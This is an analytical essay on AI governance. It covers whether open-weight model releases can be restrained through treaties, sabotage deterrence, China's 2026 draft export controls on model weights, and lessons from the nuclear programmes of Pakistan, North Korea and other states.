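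Open weights could also undermine the verification. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need fewer human experts, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer people for spies to watch. It would need only hidden chips and a capable enough model, and an open-weight release would supply the model for free. He recommends first preventing the development of such models, and then using company security, regulation and international norms to stop their weights from spreading. Countries that had agreed to limit research would have a reason to oppose each other's releases even if they didn't worry about criminals or terrorists.

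### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think treaties without verification are "toothless", and that countries will abandon them unless they are backed by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they rely instead on a deterrent they believe already exists. They argue that if one great power came close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would rather wreck the project than let it finish, because they would be in danger whether that power kept control of the system or lost it. Each power knows this about the others, so none dares to build such a system. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

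A threatened country could start with spying, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centres. Proponents hope that the milder options would be enough. They want each side to know in advance what would provoke the other, and they want data centres built far from cities in case strikes do happen. The threat would also give countries a reason to accept inspections, since a government that can show its data centre is only running a chatbot has less to fear.

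They treat weaker actors differently. A great power has a lot to lose, so threats can change what it intends to do. Terrorist groups and small pariah states are less predictable, so the authors would try to limit what those actors are able to do, by keeping advanced chips, dangerous weights and unrestricted access to powerful models away from them. They want the great powers to cooperate on this, as the United States and Russia did to secure nuclear material after the Soviet collapse.

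These policies do not fit open-weight release well. Threats may influence the government that allows a release, if it is a great power, but they can't deter everyone who downloads the model. The authors think that publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them. Yet they intend the threat of sabotage for a country seeking a monopoly on powerful AI, and a country that publishes a model gives up its monopoly on it. To prevent publication, they propose that countries agree to ban the release of weights with virologist-level skills. Their own reasoning about treaties implies that this ban would also need to be backed by force, but they do not say who would attack whom over a release.

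Sabotage can delay or spoil a training run, but it does little against a finished model, because the developer can keep copies of the weights elsewhere. Outsiders would therefore have to act before they knew how dangerous the model was, and possibly before its developer had decided whether to publish it.

The most common worry about the scheme is that it could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that AI projects might become very hard to hack or infiltrate. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer part of this worry by arguing that nobody can practically shield a huge data centre from attack, because burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. But that only makes the missile threat more believable,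 not safer to carry out.

For the standoff to be stable, each side must also be able to see and damage the other's projects, as Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. That is plausible for the few enormous data centres that train the best models. It is less plausible for developers that use fewer chips and accept being some months behind, and most open-weight models come from such developers.

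A threat of sabotage is most believable when the country making it thinks its survival is at stake. Nobody would risk war with China over a model like K3, and Beijing knows that. The threat might stop the release of a catastrophically dangerous model if outsiders recognized the danger during training, but it would do little to stop a steady series of releases, each somewhat more dangerous than the last.

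### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments did discuss AI risks a good deal in the autumn of 2026. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their existing arrangement for trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping was visiting Washington that week, and the two governments then agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

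The US and China have committed to little. The White House said the dialogue's purpose was "to exchange views on risks and benefits". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces its statement next to a nearly identical Chinese one, and neither passage mentions model weights. Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

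The US and China were due to hold their next talks at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that he hoped to use them to build a channel for the two countries to warn each other of risks, and to compare standards for testing models, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) ("Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' with China at Shenzhen APEC meeting"). Shared testing standards would matter for open weights, because a ban on releasing virologist-level models is useless unless both sides can agree which models those are.

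Rules about release itself were still only a suggestion. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin on 24 November 2026 that the US and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, "What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?").

Other governments tried to bring in more countries. On 9 November, six of them, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), reported that the signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States and China, the two governments with authority over the most capable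 developers.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Both were still proposals in early December.

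None of these agreements or proposals, as governments and reporters described them, restricts the publication of weights. They resemble the early steps that Scher and colleagues recommend, such as hotlines between Washington and Beijing and exchanges of information. Their plan adds advance notice of major training runs and deployments slightly later, and limits on training later still. The new channel is for incidents, so it would most naturally be used after something had gone wrong. An American official worried about the next Kimi model could presumably use it to complain before its release, but the published terms don't oblige China to give notice of a release or to delay one.

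## The view that the releasing government's own interests decide

China could also delay or stop a release for its own reasons. Some people expect open-weight publishing to end that way, if it ends at all. A government allows publication while it is useful and withdraws permission when it harms the government's interests, whatever foreigners want.

The condition for a threat to work, *q* × *L* > *G*, took as given *G*, the government's gain from publishing a model instead of keeping it private. This view focuses on what determines *G*. It is the benefit of publishing minus the harm the government expects to suffer itself, and both can change within months. If *G* falls close to zero, the threat of a small penalty will be enough to stop the release, even if the penalty is unlikely to be imposed. If *G* falls below zero, the government will stop the release without being threatened.

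The view can be tested only if its supporters say in advance which changes would lead a government to close its models. If "interests" means whatever a government ends up doing, the view fits any outcome. For China, plausible changes are a plentiful supply of chips, a lead over American models that it would lose a lot by giving away, and a serious attack on Chinese systems using a Chinese model. None of these has clearly happened, but Beijing's policy changed considerably during 2026, and the record partly shows what officials were considering.

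### What Beijing gains from open models

China is short of computing power. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in May that China had 5% of America's compute and was two years behind as a result. He was speaking to investors, however, and Epoch AI's figures imply a share closer to 20%. America's four biggest technology firms spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese equivalents spent less than $40 billion.

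Webster points out that a company with too few chips has trouble serving its customers while it trains its next model. Publishing the weights moves much of the work of serving customers onto other people's hardware, and lets developers around the world improve the model at no cost to its maker.

Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their hardware and software directly to a leading model. This matters because, by Liang's estimate, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. There are signs of progress. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) ("Chinese models lead the global open-source ecosystem, with over 10 billion downloads") describes a trillion-parameter model that the delivery company Meituan trained and ran entirely on Chinese chips.

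Cheung and Wang also give independence as a reason. A ministry, bank or army unit that holds a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no provider can cut it off. That is a good reason for the Chinese government to want the weights itself, but a poor reason to let foreigners have them, because Moonshot could give a private copy to every ministry in Beijing without publishing anything.

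Influence abroad does depend on publication. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and promises developing countries access to AI. Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Qwen, the open-weight family from the technology group Alibaba, and developers have posted more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that take Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. Countries are adopting the models, but their acceptance of the standards and rules is only a hope. Much of the appeal of having the weights is that a Singaporean team can retrain Qwen for its own languages and ignore Chinese rules altogether.

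These benefits would fade at different times. More chips would weaken the first reason, and Alvin Wang Graylin, in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, already calls the chip shortage a managed condition rather than a crisis. Influence would last only while the published models were good enough for foreigners to choose.

### What worries Beijing

Webster doubts the usual guess that the Communist Party will turn against open models when dissidents start using them. Getting online in China involves several layers of identity checks, developers build some political restrictions into the weights, and running a top model at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A dissident who got past these obstacles would still have to reach people over platforms that the state watches closely.

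Webster thinks hacking is a more likely trigger, though officials evidently did not regard DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. An engineer at Z.ai, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, told Cheung and Wang this was because few people have the compute to use such models on a scale that would threaten China. The one country that does, the United States, already has better models, the engineer said. Like other arguments that rely on scarce compute, this one applies only to large-scale misuse, and it gets weaker each time hardware or efficiency improves.

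The other fear is losing technology. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, regulators asked companies how to keep Western buyers from acquiring China's advanced technology and star start-ups. Regulators with that fear may want to keep a harmless model closed because it is valuable, and may not mind the release of a dangerous one that competitors have already matched. Such a policy would only incidentally give outsiders who fear misuse some of what they want.

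### From private talks to a public draft

Chinese officials had been discussing limits in private since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the discussions, and the state planning agency was also involved. On 7 July Reuters reported that the ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss the most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

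Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai ten days later, the day after K3's launch. He called for both openness and control, so the speech was not simply a promise to keep publishing models. The first of his four "views" on AI included a call to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which foreign coverage emphasized. The second was to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure "security and controllability", and he closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster traces this pairing to Xi's 2014 formula that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. He also notes that the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models existed.

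The talks continued after the speech. According to OODA Loop's account, which is based on two people involved, the ministry was consulting companies about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights and the transfer of training data abroad, while still letting overseas customers use the models as a service. Companies objected, and TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* mentions that the industry warned regulators about tighter controls.

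Meanwhile, scholars had been proposing to sort models into tiers. At a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that basic open-source technology should need only a simple filing, that frontier technology should face security assessments and real export controls, and that core technology bearing on national security should in principle not be released openly. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid publishing any model whose weights could help someone synthesize the components of biological or chemical weapons. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining tiers to the public. The draft rule that followed in October has tiers, but it restricts open release far less than Chen or Huang proposed.

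### Announcement No. 48

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48 of 2026"), the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The public had until 15 November to comment.

The draft puts a model's weights on the restricted list if the model meets any one of three tests:

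- training it took 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten

The draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies across AI, biomedicine and solar power, and restrict another 26, which would need a licence. The prohibited ones include AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, while AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is only restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure.

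The exceptions matter more for open weights than the list does. The controls don't cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that future open-source releases get automatic licences, so companies can in effect export as soon as they file. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) ("China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar") put both exceptions in its opening summary, next to the 2-trillion-parameter limit.

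The treatment of a restricted model would depend on how it reached foreign users:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| The weights were already public | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| A foreign customer installs the model on its own servers | Ordinary export licence |
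| Foreigners use an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Foreigners use a lightweight version on their own devices | Outside the controls |

A Chinese developer would therefore face a closer review for giving its weights to one bank in Singapore than for giving them to everybody. This makes little sense as a safety rule, but more sense if the ministry mainly wants to stop valuable technology from leaving through private deals and regards open publication as a benefit to China. A company that could not get a licence to install a model for a foreign customer could also avoid the restriction by publishing the weights for the customer to download. The ministry could prevent this by refusing to process the filing, since the spokesperson said only that licensing would "basically" be immediate, but the draft as described gives no grounds for refusing.

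### A future model the size of Kimi K3

K3 is exempt because its weights have been public since July. A new model with the same 2.8 trillion parameters would be restricted because of its size, regardless of its capabilities.

The computing test might well miss it. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so if nearly all its parameters are in the experts, about 50 billion are active for any one token. Moonshot's training data is another matter, but People's Daily mentions 36 trillion tokens as the training behind the Singaporean model built on Qwen. With that much text, a model shaped like K3 would need

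6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is about a ninth of the limit. The estimate leaves out the parameters that every token uses, and any later training by trial and error, so the true figure could be several times higher. Even so, the size test would probably do the work. (The limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a hundred times lower, and that treaty would ban the training itself.)

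A developer could avoid the size test by training a smaller model on more text, but a good one would probably still reach the global top ten. A model could be ranked before its weights are published, as K3 was. Moonshot offered K3 as a service eleven days before publishing the weights, and within a day it had taken first place on a well-known leaderboard for web programming.

The ranking test measures a model's lead over others, which reveals little about its danger. If ten better models appear, a model that can help someone build a biological weapon drops off the list without becoming any safer, unless it meets one of the other tests. In answers to reporters that CCTV News published on 16 October, the spokesperson said the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. That is reasonable for protecting an industry, but someone trying to prevent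 catastrophic misuse would want a fixed limit.

So Moonshot could sell access to its new model at once, file for its automatic licence, and publish. The main uncertainty is how officials would interpret the draft's ban on technology for generating malicious code. If they applied it only to specialized hacking tools, it would hardly affect a general model. But any model that programs well can write some malicious code, and if officials decided that a strong enough general model counted as prohibited technology, the model could not get an automatic licence. This ban is the part of the draft that Beijing could most easily use to stop a release for safety reasons.

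### What happened next

Exporters had to start registering on the day the new system was announced, even though the catalogue was not yet final. They had to register before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing it for foreign use, and the requirement covered exports already under way. The registration form asks for the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price, questions that suit a sale to a known customer better than a file that anyone can download.

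Authorities nevertheless used the system for open models. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration had taken six days at most. Publicizing the approvals so quickly was probably meant to reassure developers and foreign users. It also made clear to every other Chinese company that open releases now went through registration.

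EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights were public by the same day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was a better test, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a "3T-class" model, well over the 2-trillion-parameter limit. Moonshot had promised the weights for 4 November, according to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), and TechNode reported them on Hugging Face the next morning. Yuyuan Tantian's announcement had not named Moonshot, but it is hard to believe that a company would advertise its release date under the new rules and then not file the required paperwork.

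No final catalogue seems to have appeared in the three weeks after comments closed on 15 November, which would leave the temporary registration in force. The best public clue to official thinking is the 21 November article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. It praised open weights for giving developing countries cheap access to advanced AI, and used K3.1 Pro's release as its first example. It also cited the industry ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models. The article does not commit the commerce ministry to anything, but the newspaper probably would not have printed it if the leadership were about to forbid releases like K3.1 Pro. It also suggests that the ministries' interests differ, since the industry ministry counts foreign downloads as a success, while the commerce ministry has spent part of the year discussing how to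 limit them.

Some foreign observers were more worried. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, saw the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open models. The releases in October and November do not refute that, because Beijing could be building the means to restrict open models while it still wants them released.

### Whether Beijing could hold its own developers back

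Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop its companies from releasing weights, by law or otherwise. The large developers have offices, bank accounts and executives in China, and they need officials' permission to operate. Generative AI services must register under rules from 2023, and an article in Lawfare calls this registration a "survival condition". A company that published a model against orders would risk its whole Chinese business.

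Developers are therefore unlikely to defy the rule openly. The harder problem is that they may misjudge whether it covers their model, honestly or because it suits them. The duty to register falls on the exporter, so the developer has to decide first whether its model is on the list. Parameters are easy to count. Training compute is harder for an outsider to check, and a company can argue about which experiments belong to a run. Dangerous hacking skills are harder still to check, because the result depends on how thoroughly someone tests the model. CNAS warns that without reliable measurements some judgements will be wrong, and an open model that passes a badly designed test will still spread worldwide.

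Developers have strong reasons to settle doubtful cases in their own favor. In an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang, Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said the company kept its best model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after seeing the attention DeepSeek got by publishing its weights. He also said a Chinese company has to be open to get into the American market because "people just don't accept your API". If Z.ai were told to keep its weights private, it could lose customers it has no other way to reach.

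But the industry is divided over open release. ByteDance keeps its main models closed. Alibaba publishes most of the Qwen family but held back Qwen 3 Max, and Chinese media reported an argument inside the company in January between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who wanted income from the API. Companies like these might tolerate a ban, or even welcome one that also stopped their rivals from giving away a competing product. Smaller developers that rely on openness for attention and trust would resist it most.

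Legal liability adds only moderate pressure. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, under a recent opinion from the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a software-based AI system is liable for harm only if it is at fault. A developer that followed the official procedure before publishing would presumably have a decent defence.

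Leaks are a different kind of failure, because a single leak is enough to defeat a ban on release. Even under a ban, the weights would still exist on the developer's computers and perhaps on its partners', as K3's did at Inferact before release day. They might also be abroad, since the draft offers automatic licences to companies that run restricted models on their own foreign clouds. This is good for business but makes the files easier for foreign spies and thieves to reach. In the July talks, officials raised the possibility of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law. That might frighten employees in China, but it would do little to stop a hacker elsewhere. A ban would also give thieves more reason to steal the weights, since they could no longer expect to get them free.

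Even so, preventing official publication would achieve a lot. A stolen model would reach fewer people at first, respectable hosting sites and cloud companies would be reluctant to offer it, and its maker would not help anyone run it. Even if some models leaked, outsiders would be safer than they are now, when developers publish the same files on schedule.

### What moved Beijing in 2026

The timing suggests that talks with Washington did not produce the draft. The two governments held their AI dialogue under their trade-talks arrangement in late September, only about three weeks before Announcement No. 48. Chinese officials had been discussing controls since June, and TechRepublic had already identified the export catalogue as the likely place for them. The ministries say they consulted research institutes, industry groups and the main companies before publishing. Diplomacy may have affected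 the timing or wording, but work on the controls was already well under way.

The spokesperson did mention foreign relations, telling Xinhua that China wants to work with other countries, on the basis of mutual respect, against the risks of AI technology spreading and getting out of control. The spokesperson also said that members of the new Shanghai organization will get easier access to technology. The ministry called the revision routine and aimed at no country, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) connected it to competition with Washington. Both descriptions could be true, because a government can write a rule for its own reasons and then find it useful in negotiations. The commerce ministry is well placed to use the catalogue that way, since it manages the catalogue and spoke for China about the AI dialogue.

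Domestic concerns explain more of the draft's contents. The spokesperson justified the ban on malware technology by citing the danger of attacks on China's own infrastructure, defence industry and government systems. The restrictions on private transfers match the worry about foreign buyers raised in July. The easy terms for open release fit the gains that Cheung and Wang describe. If Washington's fear of open weights had driven the draft, the open-source exception would probably have been the first provision removed.

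American policy has still influenced Beijing's calculation, though not in the way American critics of open weights would like. Chip controls contribute to Chinese companies' shortage of compute, which is one reason they publish their weights. Graylin reports that export controls and blacklisting have replaced tariffs as Beijing's main grievance. If so, they are also what Beijing would most want to discuss in return for any promise about releases.

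Foreign opinion may have had more effect on Moonshot than on the government. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before it published K3.1 Pro. This can be more durable than teaching a model to refuse, because someone who wanted the skills back would have to supply the missing training. Chinese developers were under scrutiny abroad over hacking at the time, but Beijing had also proposed a ban on technology for generating malware a week before the launch. Moonshot probably began the work before the proposal appeared, since retraining a model of that size takes time, though it may have known the proposal was coming. *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, listed the deliberate limit on cyberattacks among the model's selling points.

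The draft's main use to a foreign government is to give its negotiators something specific to ask for. They could ask China to replace the automatic licence with a real safety review for the few models that can do serious damage in hacking or biology. China would give up much less by agreeing to this than by abandoning open models, which would mean sacrificing customers, prestige and help for its chipmakers. Beijing has also already said that it fears the same technology in the wrong hands.

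## What Pakistan and North Korea show

Outsiders have pressed governments to give up nuclear weapons programmes since the 1960s, so there is a long record of how governments respond. People who think nobody can stop a determined government usually cite Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which first attempted a test in 2006.

The cases of Pakistan and North Korea support that view only if outsiders tried hard to stop them and failed. In some of the most important years, outsiders hardly tried because they had higher priorities.

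The hardest step in building a nuclear bomb is making the explosive material, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). One way is to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the useful isotope. The other is to make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant. Pakistan tried both, and North Korea began with plutonium.

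### Pakistan, 1972–1998

In December 1971 Pakistan lost a war with India and lost East Pakistan, where more than half its people lived. A month later its new president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gathered the country's scientists in Multan and asked them to build a nuclear bomb. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, quotes Bhutto in the magazine Asterisk as having once said that Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" if they had to. India's nuclear test in May 1974 made the project more urgent.

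France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant. In August 1976 the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, offered Bhutto attack aircraft if he would give up the plant, and Bhutto refused. The US then had more success pressing France, which was already losing enthusiasm for such exports and pulled out of the deal in 1978. The French contractor had already handed over most of the plans, but the project stalled without French equipment.

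By then Pakistan had another route. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. He went home in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers, and was soon running an enrichment plant at Kahuta with parts bought from European firms. The Dutch authorities were already suspicious of him. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked them to leave Khan alone so that it could watch him. If Lubbers was right, outsiders passed up the easiest chance anyone had to set the programme back, which was to arrest Khan.

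China also helped Pakistan, with which it shared a rival in India. In the early 1980s it reportedly gave Pakistan the design of a bomb China had already tested and, by Khan's account, 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about two weapons. The United States was seeking China's support against the Soviet Union and did little more than complain.

American law was stricter on nuclear proliferation than American policy was. A 1976 amendment barred aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without accepting full inspections, and President Carter used it to cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Within days Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told him that the United States could no longer let nuclear concerns determine its security policy towards Pakistan. It needed Pakistan as a route for arming the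 Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress waived the sanctions for six years, and the Reagan administration promised $3.2 billion in aid and agreed to sell Pakistan 40 F-16 fighter jets.

In 1984 Reagan asked Pakistan not to enrich uranium beyond 5%. Pakistan did so anyway, and US aid continued. A 1985 law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device before aid could continue. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so every year through 1989, the year Soviet troops left Afghanistan. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and sanctions returned. Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, a study of why weapons programmes succeed or fail, dates Pakistan's first usable weapon to 1990, 18 years after the meeting in Multan.

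The United States lifted its main sanctions for most of the decade in which Pakistan finished the bomb. Bell et al. (2023) list Pakistan among the countries that made deals with Washington to keep their nuclear arsenals hidden. Nobody knows whether steady pressure would have stopped Pakistan. Bhutto and his successors had powerful reasons to continue, but Pakistan also badly wanted American weapons and money.

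The failure in 1998 is harder to excuse, because this time outsiders had made preventing a test their priority. After India tested on 11 and 13 May, President Clinton telephoned Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, several times and offered aid and aircraft if he held back. Despite these offers, and threats as well, Pakistan tested on 28 May and again two days later. Some of the sanctions that followed were gone within months, and Washington waived most of the rest in September 2001, when it again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

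### North Korea, 1985–2006

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, and in the spring of 1994 it unloaded fuel from its Yongbyon reactor containing enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. The Pentagon drew up plans to destroy the site. Its planners expected the raid to work, but North Korea had thousands of artillery guns within range of Seoul, and the planners thought a war could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

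Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme and eventually dismantle it. In return, an American-led consortium would supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and build two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003 for the reactors.

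The freeze lasted eight years. Inspectors watched the fuel, and work stopped for good on two larger reactors that could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But Congress was slow to pay for the oil, and the consortium did not pour concrete for the new reactors until August 2002. North Korea, meanwhile, secretly bought centrifuge technology from Khan.

American officials confronted North Korea about the centrifuges in October 2002, and the consortium stopped delivering oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003, and extracted the plutonium from the Yongbyon fuel. The United States was about to invade Iraq and did not want a second war. China supplied much of North Korea's oil and food and could have done it great damage by stopping, but Beijing feared a collapse on its border more than a North Korean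 bomb. Six countries, including China and the United States, started talks in August 2003. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its weapons. That month the US Treasury took action against a bank in Macau, which froze about $25 million of North Korean money, and the talks broke down. North Korea exploded a device on 9 October 2006. The yield was so low that Hymans counts the test as a failure and dates the country's first success to 2009.

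The decision to stop the oil is still controversial. Supporters thought it absurd to keep supplying a government that was cheating. Critics reply that the centrifuges were probably years from producing a bomb, while the plutonium was ready to use, and that Washington gave up a working freeze on the plutonium to punish North Korea for the centrifuges. The critics have the better case, given what happened over the next four years. Even so, a longer freeze might not have become permanent.

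Pakistan and North Korea each had a great power with reasons to tolerate their nuclear programmes. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls this "sheltered pursuit", and counts Israel as another example. Countries that relied on secrecy did much worse. Narang says in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* that only South Africa got a bomb that way.

### The countries that stopped

Pakistan and North Korea are famous because they succeeded in getting nuclear weapons, so they are a poor guide to how often governments succeed. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, and in 1975 the CIA listed ten countries that could go nuclear. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired nuclear weapons since India's 1974 test, and South Africa later dismantled its six.

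*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Of these, 17 launched one (16 according to another summary of the paper), and ten ended up with weapons they could deliver. About two-thirds of the countries that showed an interest therefore never got a bomb.

Hymans also counts 17 serious projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. The ten that began later did much worse:

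| Country | Start | Outcome | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Abandoned | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Weapon | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Weapon | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Abandoned | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Weapon | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Undecided | – |
| Syria | 2001 | Abandoned | 6 |

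The start dates are debatable, and the average of 17 years means little because it comes from three successes. But only three of the ten projects produced weapons, so success was far from inevitable.

Outsiders didn't end every nuclear weapons project that stopped, but American pressure ended those of South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments could not expect to survive a war without American help. President Park Chung-hee began South Korea's project after the United States withdrew a division of its troops. Like Pakistan, he arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to withhold loans for power reactors and to reconsider the alliance, and South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976. Taiwan gave way to similar pressure in the 1970s and then quietly resumed work. In January 1988 the deputy head of its nuclear institute, who had been informing for the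 CIA, fled to the United States with evidence, and the Americans made Taiwan shut its research reactor.

Libya tried for 33 years to build nuclear weapons and made almost no progress, even after it bought centrifuges from Khan. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans recounts that Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. He thinks Saddam Hussein had largely given up on his scientists by the time Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Defeat in the war that followed, and the inspections after it, ended the programme.

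### Why sanctions look worse than they are

Sanctions did not stop Pakistan or North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thinks such failures are misleading because people overlook the governments that the threat of sanctions deterred from ever starting a programme. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he analysed countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiled a data set of American sanctions over nuclear weapons, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

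He found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law, sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have not stopped programmes already under way. Leaders consider the likely penalties beforehand, and those whose countries rely on American trade, aid or troops decide against starting. Only isolated governments with little to lose go ahead, so the sanctions imposed on them don't work.

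Suppose ten governments want nuclear weapons, and the threat of sanctions deters the eight that depend most on the United States. The other two start programmes and continue despite the sanctions. Anyone who looks only at the sanctions imposed will see two failures out of two, although the threat stopped eight of the ten governments. The actual trend is consistent with this kind of deterrence. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University.

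Programmes already running can be an exception. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) used Pakistan and Taiwan to argue that a credible threat can still halt one if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of punishment.

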